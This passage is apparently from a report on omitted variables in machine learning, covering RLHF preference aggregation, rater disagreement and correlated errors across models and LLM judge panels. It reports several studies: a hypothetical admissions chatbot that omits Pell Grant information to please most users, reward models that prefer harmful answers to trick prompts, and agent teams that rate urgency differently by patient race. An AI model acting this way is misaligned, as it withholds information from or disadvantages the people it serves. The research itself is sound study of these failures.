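The effects of the image and the covariate become harder to separate as the image contains more information about the covariate. If ρ is the highest correlation between any function of the image and any function of the covariate, the error in the image effect can be up to 1/(1 − ρ²) times the model's avoidable prediction error. That factor is about 1.6 when ρ is 0.6 and about 10 when ρ is 0.95.

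In simulations with artificial images, the method's estimates approached the true effect as the sample grew, however strong the confounder was, unless the image encoded the confounder perfectly. Adding more confounders slowed the improvement. When the researchers controlled for a curved effect with a straight line, more data increased the bias, because the network became better at inferring the part of the effect that the line didn't capture.

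The brain-imaging test used scans from UK Biobank, a large British health study, to predict high alcohol consumption. The researchers resampled the training data so that age was strongly related to drinking, then tested the models on a group without that strong relationship. The table shows the AUC of several models.

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network, trained without the age relation | 0.702 |
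| Ordinary network, trained with it | 0.614 |
| Network with age as an extra input | 0.612 |
| Age removed from the features after training (best method) | 0.642 |
| Last layer refitted on groups balanced by age and drinking | 0.672 |
| Last layer refitted with age as a control | 0.686 |

The control-variable method recovered about four-fifths of the lost performance. It did only slightly better than balancing the groups, but balancing requires dividing age into bands and becomes impractical with many covariates. The split in the first step also mattered. When both stages used the same data, the AUC was only 0.635.

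Age improved the predictions only because the researchers averaged over it. When they used each person's own age in the refitted model, the AUC was 0.560, lower than the ordinary network's. Adding inputs can therefore make predictions worse when a relation disappears in the new population. The developer has to know which relation to discount, as the researchers did here because they had created it.

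The method works only for recorded covariates. If the records are noisy, it removes only part of the bias, and a larger sample does not remove the rest.

### Average accuracy, group error and the effect of a decision

The comparisons of input sets measure average accuracy, and using all the inputs is a reasonable default for average accuracy when the recorded target is the right one. If the target is biased, an extra input can do harm even when the population stays the same.

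A model can be more accurate on average but less accurate for the people an omitted variable affects. In the city with polluted air, the causal model has the lower squared error, but it underestimates risk for people with the heart condition by 0.36, compared with 0.307 for the full model. In seven of Nastl and Hardt's tasks, the causal models mostly just predicted the more common outcome. Such a model can look accurate and stable while missing nearly everyone with the rarer outcome. Finding this kind of error requires measuring accuracy separately for the affected group.

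Neither measure shows what effect a decision would have. In the first city, breathless people have a risk of admission 0.107 higher than others. That helps a model predict admissions, but a drug that relieved only breathlessness would not prevent any. High blood pressure may likewise help predict diabetes without causing it.

Nastl and Hardt themselves say causal methods may be useful for the pneumonia problem, because the task is to predict deaths outside hospital from records of patients treated in hospital.

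## Whether disagreement between human raters is noise or a missing variable

Whether a language model's answer is good is a matter of judgement, so developers often have no recorded outcome to predict and ask human raters instead. A rater who disagrees with the others may have been careless, or may want something different for a reason that nobody recorded. That unrecorded reason is a missing causal variable, and a model trained on the pooled judgements can fail the people who share it.

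### From comparisons to a reward model

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe how it works once a model can follow instructions:

1. Raters see a prompt with two answers and choose the better one.
2. Developers use these choices to train a *reward model*, a network that gives each answer a score, r.
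3. They adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

The second step normally relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(A chosen over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time, and an answer that scores one point higher than the other wins 73% of the time. Training finds the scores that make the raters' choices most probable.

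Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) explain in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that the standard approach treats disagreement as noise around one fixed preference and assumes that enough labels will average it out. This approach gives each answer a single score for all raters. If 70% of choices favour answer A over answer B, A's score is 0.85 higher than B's, whether every rater picks A 70% of the time or 70% of raters always pick it and the rest never do.

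Some methods go further and estimate each rater's reliability. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) describes a model in which raters sometimes follow the shared scores and sometimes follow their exact reverse. A rater who does each half the time is guessing, so in such a model a rater who consistently wants the opposite of what most people want appears less reliable than one who guesses.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

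*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the opposing account. It defines hidden context as anything that affects raters' choices but is not an input to the reward model. This includes a rater's income, the criterion a rater was told to apply, and momentary lapses, so noise is a special case of hidden context. Noise is harmless if the hidden part of people's utility varies independently and in the same way for every answer, because the reward model then ranks answers by their average utility, except under some unusual distributions.

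In general, though, they prove that the reward model ranks answers by their *Borda count*, the average share of comparisons that an answer wins against the alternatives. The name comes from a voting rule. With unlimited data and every pair compared equally often, the best-fitting scores satisfy, for each answer a,

Σ_b P(a chosen over b) = Σ_b σ(r(a) − r(b)).

The left side is proportional to the Borda count, and the right side is larger for answers with higher scores, so the two rankings agree.

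Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The table shows how often each answer wins.

| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest score, although 60% of raters prefer A to B. The fitted scores put B ahead of A by 0.31, which implies that B would win 58% of their comparisons rather than 40%. More data would not help. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) proves that when no set of scores fits the choices, training settles on the closest probabilities the formula can produce. Optimisation then magnifies the difference. If A and B start out equally likely and the penalty has a weight of 0.1, the finished model will give B about 21 times as often as A.

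B is a defensible winner, since nobody ranks it last and 40% of raters rank A last. But developers did not choose the Borda rule, and its result depends on which answers they sampled. In the example, A would win if C made up less than a fifth of the sampled answers. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that the same problem affects direct preference optimisation, a popular method that skips the reward model. They also used simulated comparisons to estimate scores from real answers to 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. Changing the mix of sampled alternatives could change the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top option for 136.

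Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda rule also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% claimed to prefer C to B, B would win only 40% of its comparisons and A would come first.

### When a few people lose a great deal

Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Suppose that, compared with the alternative, one answer makes 80% of people better off by 1 point and 20% worse off by 10. It does harm on average, because 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2, but if everyone chooses what is better for them, it wins 80% of comparisons. The reward model therefore scores it 1.39 higher than the alternative. As with any incomplete objective, optimising harder makes the harmful answer more common.

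If the 20% lost only 1 point, the average effect would be a gain of 0.6, but people would make the same choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, for this reason, no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from such comparisons. In their hypothetical example, a college admissions chatbot learns to say less about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students, because most of its users are well off and prefer to read about other things.

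Real choices are less consistent, which gives strong preferences slightly more influence. If people choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, the 80% pick the harmful answer 73% of the time and the others almost never do, but the harmful answer still wins 58% of comparisons. *The Sign Estimator* likewise finds that the standard fit gives weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

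### Detecting hidden context

To detect hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues train a reward model that gives each answer a range of scores. In one version, the range has a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and

P(A chosen over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An answer that some raters like and others dislike should get a large s. The statistic r² is the variance of the means divided by the sum of that variance and the average s². It estimates how much of the variation in utility comes from the answers themselves, and the remainder is attributed to hidden context.

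They tested the method on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of comparisons made by human raters. Raters judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, but the reward model's input did not include the criterion. The r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined. A second version of the method, which gives each answer probabilities over a fixed set of scores, produced r² values of 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41 respectively.

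Both versions detected the mixture, but an r² of 0.53 indicates mixed criteria in one version and a single criterion in the other. A developer would therefore need to compare the result with one from similar data that lacks the suspected hidden context. The developer also cannot tell from a low r² whether the cause is noise or lasting disagreement, because both widen the range of scores.

The ranges can still be useful. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, a standard reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25.1% of the time. When the researchers used the second version and scored each answer by the bottom of its range, this fell to 13.4%, but accuracy in judging helpfulness also fell, from 68.2% to 66.2%. They did not test chatbots trained with these reward models.

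### Users who write their own prompts

Hidden context can also affect which questions people ask. Companies often collect comparisons from users who write a prompt and then choose between two answers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, show that the user can be a confounder in this setup. Medical experts, for example, are more likely than other users to ask specialist questions and to prefer technical answers.

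Suppose experts write 80% of the specialist questions and prefer the technical answer 90% of the time, while other users prefer it 20% of the time. The technical answer then wins 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 76% of the recorded comparisons. If experts were only 10% of all users and the company assigned these questions to users at random, the technical answer would win 27%. The 76% figure is accurate for the people who now ask such questions, but it is a poor guide to what a newly diagnosed patient wants, and it becomes wrong on average if more patients start using the system.

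Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated this problem with an existing version of the HH-RLHF dataset that has artificial labels for both the helpfulness and the harmlessness of every pair of responses. They varied how often the criterion matched the type of prompt, from half the time to always (as in the original dataset). They then tested the models on mismatched cases, such as a prompt from the harmlessness data judged for helpfulness.

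All three models received the criterion as an input. When criterion and prompt type always matched in training, every model scored below 55% accuracy on mismatched cases, where guessing would be right half the time. Recording the criterion was not enough, because the training data contained no examples of one kind of rater judging the other kind of prompt. Accuracy improved as the data included more mismatched cases.

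A network that learned shared features of the text and then scored them separately for each criterion did better than one that received the criterion with the text. Accuracy improved further when a second network was trained to guess the criterion from those features and the first was trained to prevent this. The correlation penalties described earlier for brain scans work similarly and can remove useful information, but here the gain in accuracy suggests that the features lost were mostly misleading.

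The features of answers can also be hard to separate. In another simulation, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar made the right choice depend mostly on following instructions and partly on truthfulness. When the two were uncorrelated in training, accuracy was 64.5% on test cases where they were negatively correlated. With a training correlation of 0.6, close to the 0.63 in the original dataset, accuracy on those cases fell to 59.7%.

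### What real raters do

Raters sometimes contradict themselves, which gives the noise view some support. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined PRISM, a large international dataset of ratings of chatbot answers. One person had scored the same exchange, a greeting and a polite reply, as 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. When a rater scored two nearly identical exchanges, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, 17% of ratings of prompts with the same meaning differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave scores of 100 and 0 to two requests for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

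The researchers classified 44 cases in PRISM in which scores for identical exchanges differed by at least 15 points. They judged that the rater had no real opinion in 25 cases and had formed one on the spot in 14. These figures describe only inconsistent ratings.

Less consistent raters in PluriHarms scored harm 13.2 points lower on average, and removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts, so the inconsistency was not random noise that averages out. Part of the link between consistency and harm scores may come from the scale itself, since someone who scores almost every prompt near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing raters removes their values along with their mistakes, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether doing so would produce better reward models.

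Other disagreement may come from forcing people to choose between answers they find equally acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysian participants judged 107 prompts, with three people per prompt, and could accept or reject each of three answers separately. For 79% of the prompts, at least two answers won majority support, so a method that keeps only the most popular answer would discard at least one that most raters accepted. One example is the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

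Chua and colleagues found that 79% of prompts had at least two majority-supported answers, which they attribute to coexisting cultural and practical perspectives. But participants accepted 65% of all answers, and if each acceptance were an independent event with that probability, about 80% of prompts would have at least two majority-supported answers. The result is good evidence that people often accept several answers, but the 79% figure alone is little evidence of why they do.

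### Separating noise from lasting disagreement

An even split between two answers can arise in at least three ways. Every rater may choose at random, half may always prefer one answer and half the other, or everyone may consider the answers tied and pick one only because they must. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous forced choices cannot distinguish these explanations, however many choices a developer collects. Yet the appropriate response is to average out the noise in the first case, personalise the answers in the second, and ask for more information in the third.

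Asking the same people twice can separate the first two explanations. Let τ be the variance between raters in their average choice, with one answer coded as +1 and the other as −1. Then

τ / 2 = (rate at which two different raters disagree) − (rate at which one rater disagrees with their own earlier choice).

When raters split evenly between two answers, two raters picked at random disagree half the time. If raters also contradict themselves half the time when asked again, τ is 0 and the split is noise. If they contradict themselves 20% of the time, τ is 0.6. If they never do, τ is 1 and the split reflects lasting differences between raters. Letting raters abstain shows when they consider the answers tied.

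Saravanan and colleagues tested this only on simulated data, with 512 ordinary choices for each pair of answers and up to 64 repeated ones. Real datasets often have a single choice per pair. The formula also assumes that a rater's two choices are independent apart from the rater's lasting preferences. If a rater remembers the first choice and repeats it, noise would look like a lasting preference. Repetition also cannot distinguish different values from different readings of the question. As Ghafouri and colleagues note, someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will be perfectly consistent.

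Identifying types of rater takes more information than showing that lasting differences exist. Suppose half of one population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half C, B, A. In a second population, half rank them A, C, B and half B, C, A. Every pair splits evenly in both populations, so anonymous pairwise comparisons can't distinguish them, but a few complete rankings would. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, argue for such three-way preferences. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) also states that identifying types requires rankings of at least three answers.

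Sometimes a missing variable causes no disagreement between raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that stressful working conditions could make raters favour answers that offer immediate emotional validation. If strain affects 20% of choices and raises the chance of choosing such an answer by 15 percentage points, the overall rate rises by 3 points, and adding more raters doesn't reduce that increase. Starting from an even split, the log-odds of choosing the answer rise by 0.12. If every rater worked under the same strain, their choices could agree closely and still be biased. These numbers are illustrative, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no data from raters to test the hypothesis.

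### What the remedies cost

The easiest way to record context is to note which choices came from the same person. Shirali and colleagues prove that pairs of choices by the same rater are enough to estimate how much preferences vary between people and to partly correct standard training, which is impossible with anonymous data. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest also asking raters for their reasons or using information about their background, which takes more time and reduces privacy.

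They regard random assignment of prompts as the best protection against confounding by users. But people would then have to judge answers to questions they would never have asked. A layperson comparing two specialist answers may have no real preference, so removing the confounding this way could add empty responses like those Ghafouri and colleagues found.

Ranking three answers takes a rater longer than choosing between two, because it involves up to three comparisons. Repeating questions uses up choices that could have covered new prompts. Developers could limit this extra work by collecting rankings and repeats for only a small sample, though the sample would show disagreement only about the kinds of prompt it included. Letting raters abstain adds much less work, but it yields fewer choices for training.

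If developers know the types of rater, they can train a separate reward model for each and average the scores. This requires enough data from every type, and the computation and storage required grow with the number of types. Shirali and colleagues also found a way to train a single model, using only pairs on which all types agree. When preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the odds that everyone prefers A rather than B depend on the sum of the types' score differences, which is enough to calculate their average.

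The drawback is that this method discards a lot of data. If each type chose between two responses at random, three types would all agree a quarter of the time, and ten types only once in 512. The researchers prove that with more than three types, any direct method that reliably finds the best model must discard every disagreement. In a test with three invented types, who preferred short, medium-length or long text, the method raised a reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%. This improvement also required more labels, because the researchers built the training set by redrawing the simulated choices until all three types agreed.

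Averaging the scores of separate models treats how consistently people choose as a measure of how much they care. But someone may reject every answer with a spelling mistake without caring much about spelling. Large losses are also hard to measure this way. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, people would choose an answer that loses them 10 points about once in 22,000 comparisons, so no realistic number of direct comparisons could measure the loss accurately. Asking raters for numerical scores would measure intensity more directly, and Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting such scores by least squares recovers average utility. However, the repeated ratings in PRISM show that numerical scores can be unstable.

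Developers could also choose an explicit rule for combining preferences. An and Du (2026) argue in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that loss functions already act as such rules, usually unexamined. In the example with three answers, a majority vote between A and B would select A, while the Borda rule would select B. Stating the rule lets people contest it, but someone then has to justify it, and raters who know the rule may misreport their preferences to exploit it.

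Comparisons also limit the rules for combining different types' scores. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted average of the scores gives a ranking that does not depend on their arbitrary features. This rules out maximising the score of the worst-off type, which would be the counterpart of worst-group training. Adding 5 points to all of one type's scores would change none of its choices but could change which type appears worst off. To protect the worst-off type, a developer would need another measure of how well each type fares.

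## Whether several models make the same errors about the same people

Disagreement between raters can be a sign that a variable is missing, but models that lack the same variable may agree and all be wrong. People often rely on a second judgement to correct the first. A patient can seek a second opinion, a rejected applicant can try another employer, and a developer can have several models vote. These safeguards work if the models err about different people, but not if the models share an omission.

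Suppose three models are each wrong about 10% of people. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong about only 0.1% of people (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), and a majority vote is wrong about 2.8%. If one missing variable causes every error, all three models are wrong about the same 10%, and so is the vote. If the missing variable makes every model wrong about the same 5% of people, and their other errors are independent, all three are wrong about 5.01% of people and the vote is wrong about 5.8%. Adding more models would bring the vote's error rate closer to 5% but never below it.

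Averaging risk scores has the same limit. If a hundred models all lack the heart diagnosis and any data correlated with it, each predicts a risk of about 0.24 for everyone. Their average is also about 0.24, which is 0.36 too low for people with the condition.

### Cases that every system fails

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, describe the concern that applicants could find themselves locked out of a market if all employers or lenders use the same algorithm. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, extended the question to different models built from shared components, such as training data. Their measure is

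H = (share of people whom every model fails) / (product of the models' failure rates).

H averages 1 if failures are independent. In the example above, it is 100 when one variable causes every failure and about 50 in the mixed case.

The researchers used German credit records and US census data to train models for several tasks, such as predicting a person's employment, income and health insurance. They trained the models either all on the same people or each on a separate sample of the same population. Sharing the training data generally raised H but hardly changed the error rates, so comparing accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference. On the census data, H was also higher for individuals than for racial groups, for which it was mostly close to 1.

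Results were mixed for foundation models, which are large pre-trained models that developers adapt to many tasks. On photographs of celebrities, models adapted from a shared foundation model had less overlap in their failures than models trained from scratch.

Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, studied products that companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon were already selling. They used an audit that tested three commercial systems on each of 11 datasets of faces, speech and text. The table gives four examples. The third column multiplies the three systems' error rates together.

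| Task and dataset | Error rates | All three wrong if independent | All three wrong in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facial emotion (RAFDB) | 28.3%, 34.3%, 38.8% | 3.8% | 15.2% |
| Spoken commands (DIGIT) | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| Sentiment of text (WAIMAI) | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 0.3% | 6.5% |
| Spoken commands (FLUENT) | 1.9%, 2.5%, 8.1% | 0.004% | 1.0% |

Updates to the systems did little for the cases that all three got wrong. When one system improved between 2020 and 2022, these cases made up 27% of the errors it could have corrected but only 10% of those it did correct. On WAIMAI, an update to Amazon's system fixed 78 such cases but created 78 new ones.

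The cases in this audit are images, recordings and texts, so the results do not show how often every model is wrong about the same person. Toups and colleagues came closer to measuring this with 656 photographs of skin lesions, each with a biopsy result. On the darkest skin, two diagnostic models were both wrong 8.2 percentage points more often than they would be if their errors were independent, compared with 1.5 points less often on the lightest skin. Two dermatologists' errors were not independent either, and they overlapped even more than the models' errors did, but to a similar extent for every skin tone.

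### Language models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from Hugging Face's leaderboard, and 71 models on 14,042 questions from Stanford's HELM leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first set and 60% on the second. If they had chosen at random among the wrong answers, they would have agreed about 13% and 33% of the time. Some agreement above these random rates is expected, because one wrong answer is often more plausible than the others.

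Sharing a developer raised agreement by about 7 percentage points on the Hugging Face questions and 2 points on HELM. More accurate models also agreed more in their errors. In the researchers' regression for HELM, two models of average accuracy from different developers choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both are wrong, rising to 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate. So although more accurate models make fewer mistakes, a second model is less likely to reveal the ones that remain.

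*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) similarly found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but with four options per question, 15 random guesses would include the right answer 98.7% of the time.

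The answer format affects how often all models appear to fail on the same question. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 67 frontier models and found that the share of questions they all got wrong was near zero on multiple-choice tests but not on open-ended mathematics and code. Results also differed between the two formats when the same set of science questions was used. On the open-ended tasks, estimates based on the correlation between pairs of models understated the all-wrong rate by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3.

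### Job applicants whom every employer rejects

Kim and colleagues also had 20 language models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 jobs. They then simulated employers that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all the employers used the same model for the same job, 75% would get none. Some of the applicants who got no interview may have been unsuited to the work.

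A shared model looks better when each employer has one job to fill. In a simulated market with 60 applicants and 30 jobs, 30 people went without work however employers ranked them. When every employer used the same model, the successful applicants got jobs they liked more, because the same people received several offers and could choose. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) also questions whether using one algorithm raises the risk of systemic exclusion. But a variable that every employer's model omits can still affect which people go without work, even if their number stays the same.

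*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 4.2 million real applications to 156 employers that used the same vendor, pymetrics. The vendor's models score applicants on how they play a set of online games. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none. If the ten decisions were independent, each with the average rejection rate of 42%, only about one applicant in 6,000 would be rejected from all ten.

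The researchers then ran a sample of 939 applicants through 495 of the vendor's models. At least 52 models recommended each applicant. But applicants who applied to randomly selected positions related to their earlier choices would need 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection from all of them below 0.1%. If the models' decisions were independent, they would need ten.

By contrast, researchers in an earlier experiment sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies, and the pattern of responses matched what would be expected if each company decided independently. This is weak evidence that ordinary employers err independently, because the researchers made the applications about equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ways that many employers would notice. The pymetrics records also do not show who could have done the job, so an applicant who was rejected everywhere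 was not necessarily rejected in error.

### Teams of models as a safeguard

Developers increasingly use language models to check one another. To estimate how much independent information a panel provides, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) uses the formula

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)φ),

where n is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6 votes. All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items, where independent errors would predict fewer than one item in total.

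Using models from different families helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, start from the chance that two models with error rates p₁ and p₂ are both wrong,

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. If both error rates are 20% and ρ is 0.36, both models are wrong 9.8% of the time. Reducing ρ to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2%, but reducing the error rates to 15% instead lowers it to 6.8%.

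The researchers tested 15 models on true and false claims, reading each model's judgement from its internal activity. With one method, the correlation was 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share was slightly higher for pairs from different families.

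Choosing models by how they behave may work better than choosing them by family. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) estimated how differently 38 models write by measuring how well their responses to the same prompts compress together. Teams of five models chosen for their differences gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than other equally capable teams.

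Letting the models debate appears to add little. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), the most consistent effect of debate among three agents was stronger agreement on wrong answers. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) found that mixed teams of three small models that debated for three rounds did no better than a vote among nine separate answers from the same models.

*Disparity Laundering* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) is the most direct test of whether teams remove a bias for or against particular people. Teams of five agents rated the urgency of 120 real emergency cases, in versions that differed only in the word for the patient's race. In all 20 combinations of five model families and four ways of organising the discussion, the teams rated the Black version of a patient as more urgent on average than the White version. The gaps were small, between 0.02 and 0.07 of a level on a five-level scale.

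In one case, three of the five agents initially rated the Black version a full level more urgent, and the other two did the same after one round of discussion. Telling the agents to correct their own bias widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations. Removing the racial terms just before the final decision had little effect, because the agents' earlier ratings already reflected them. Removing the terms from the start necessarily eliminated the gap, with little change in accuracy.

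This experiment varies a demographic word that the agents receive, and the bias comes from their response to that word, so the experiment does not isolate an omitted cause. Each team was five copies of one model, so the study does not test whether a mixed team would do better. But all five model families had the same bias before any discussion began, so mixing them probably would not remove it.

### Rival explanations for shared errors

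Common training data is the explanation for shared errors with the best support from controlled tests, because Bommasani and colleagues (2022) changed the data while keeping the tasks the same. Their result cannot show how much of the overlap in commercial systems' errors comes from shared data, since companies rarely disclose what they train on. The evidence from model families is mixed. Kim and colleagues found more agreement between models from the same developer, but *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found no clear difference between same-family pairs and other pairs when 15 small models made rough numerical estimates.

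In that study, two models' average errors on the same question had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 with less weight on extreme values. The study tested whether faulty labels caused these shared errors. An audit flagged 5.5% of the questions as possibly having a wrong answer in the key, but removing them changed the models' average shared error by only 5.3%. Faulty labels could matter more elsewhere. For example, if every hospital's model predicts cost as a stand-in for medical need, all of them will understate the needs of the same patients.

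Hard cases can also make errors coincide. Suppose three models each have an error rate of 10%, but a quarter of the cases have 3.5 times the average error rate. Even if the models err independently at each level of difficulty, all three will fail on 1.07% of cases, about eleven times as many as if every case were equally hard. Toups and colleagues needed differences in difficulty of roughly this size to fit their data, and they considered such differences extreme. They also found that systems failed together more often on faces whose emotion human annotators disagreed about, but some faces that nearly all annotators labelled the same way were still misclassified by every system.

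Chance can also make models wrong about the same people. Suppose three models are given the heart diagnosis, estimate each person's risk exactly, and predict admission whenever that risk is above 50%. All three will be wrong about the same 22% of people, and H will be about 21. An average residual far from zero among people with the condition is therefore better evidence of a missing cause than a high rate of shared failure.

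In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the two leaderboards and allowed questions to differ in difficulty. Much of the excess correlation disappeared, and some of it became slightly negative. But they estimated difficulty from the models' own answers. When they included only OpenAI's models, the correlation among those models seemed to vanish, because the method treated every question they all failed as hard. The researchers also prove that a flexible enough account of difficulty can explain any pattern of agreement.

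This is a serious problem for anyone looking for a missing cause. If every model lacks the heart diagnosis, people with the condition will look like hard cases, although a doctor who knew the diagnosis could easily estimate their risk.

Missing inputs are a plausible explanation for the shared errors. The pymetrics models all lack whatever the games fail to measure. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) concludes that agents with the same model and evidence will probably need independent evidence or different models to improve. But these studies leave the explanation largely untested, because none of them adds a missing variable to see whether the shared errors disappear.

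Adding the missing variable to only one model may not correct the models' combined prediction. If one of three models uses the heart diagnosis, it correctly predicts a risk of 0.6 for people with the condition, while the other two predict 0.24. The average is 0.36, which is still 0.24 too low, and a majority vote on whether the risk exceeds 50% gives the wrong answer.

### A design that could tell them apart

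Researchers would need a population with trustworthy outcome records and data on a variable, Z, that strongly affects some people. They could then train several models under every combination of three conditions: the same or different sources of training data, ordinary or carefully checked labels, and inputs with or without Z. All the models would make predictions for the same new people.

| Explanation | Change that should reduce the shared error |
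|---|---|
| Common training data | Training each model on data from a different source |
| Common labels | Training on the checked labels |
| Missing input | Adding Z, mainly for the people it affects |
| Hard cases | None of the three |

Because any useful input may reduce errors, the researchers should also test a different variable that improves overall accuracy by the same amount. If Z is the missing cause, adding it should reduce the average residual among the people it affects much more than adding the other variable does. The researchers should judge how difficult each case is without using the models, for example by asking experts who have the full records.

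Retraining large language models this many times would be expensive, but researchers could vary the information in the prompt instead. They could adapt Wang and colleagues' paired cases by replacing the racial term with a medically relevant fact, such as an earlier diagnosis that changes how urgently the patient needs care. If several model families made the same error without that fact but not with it, the missing input would be the likely cause.
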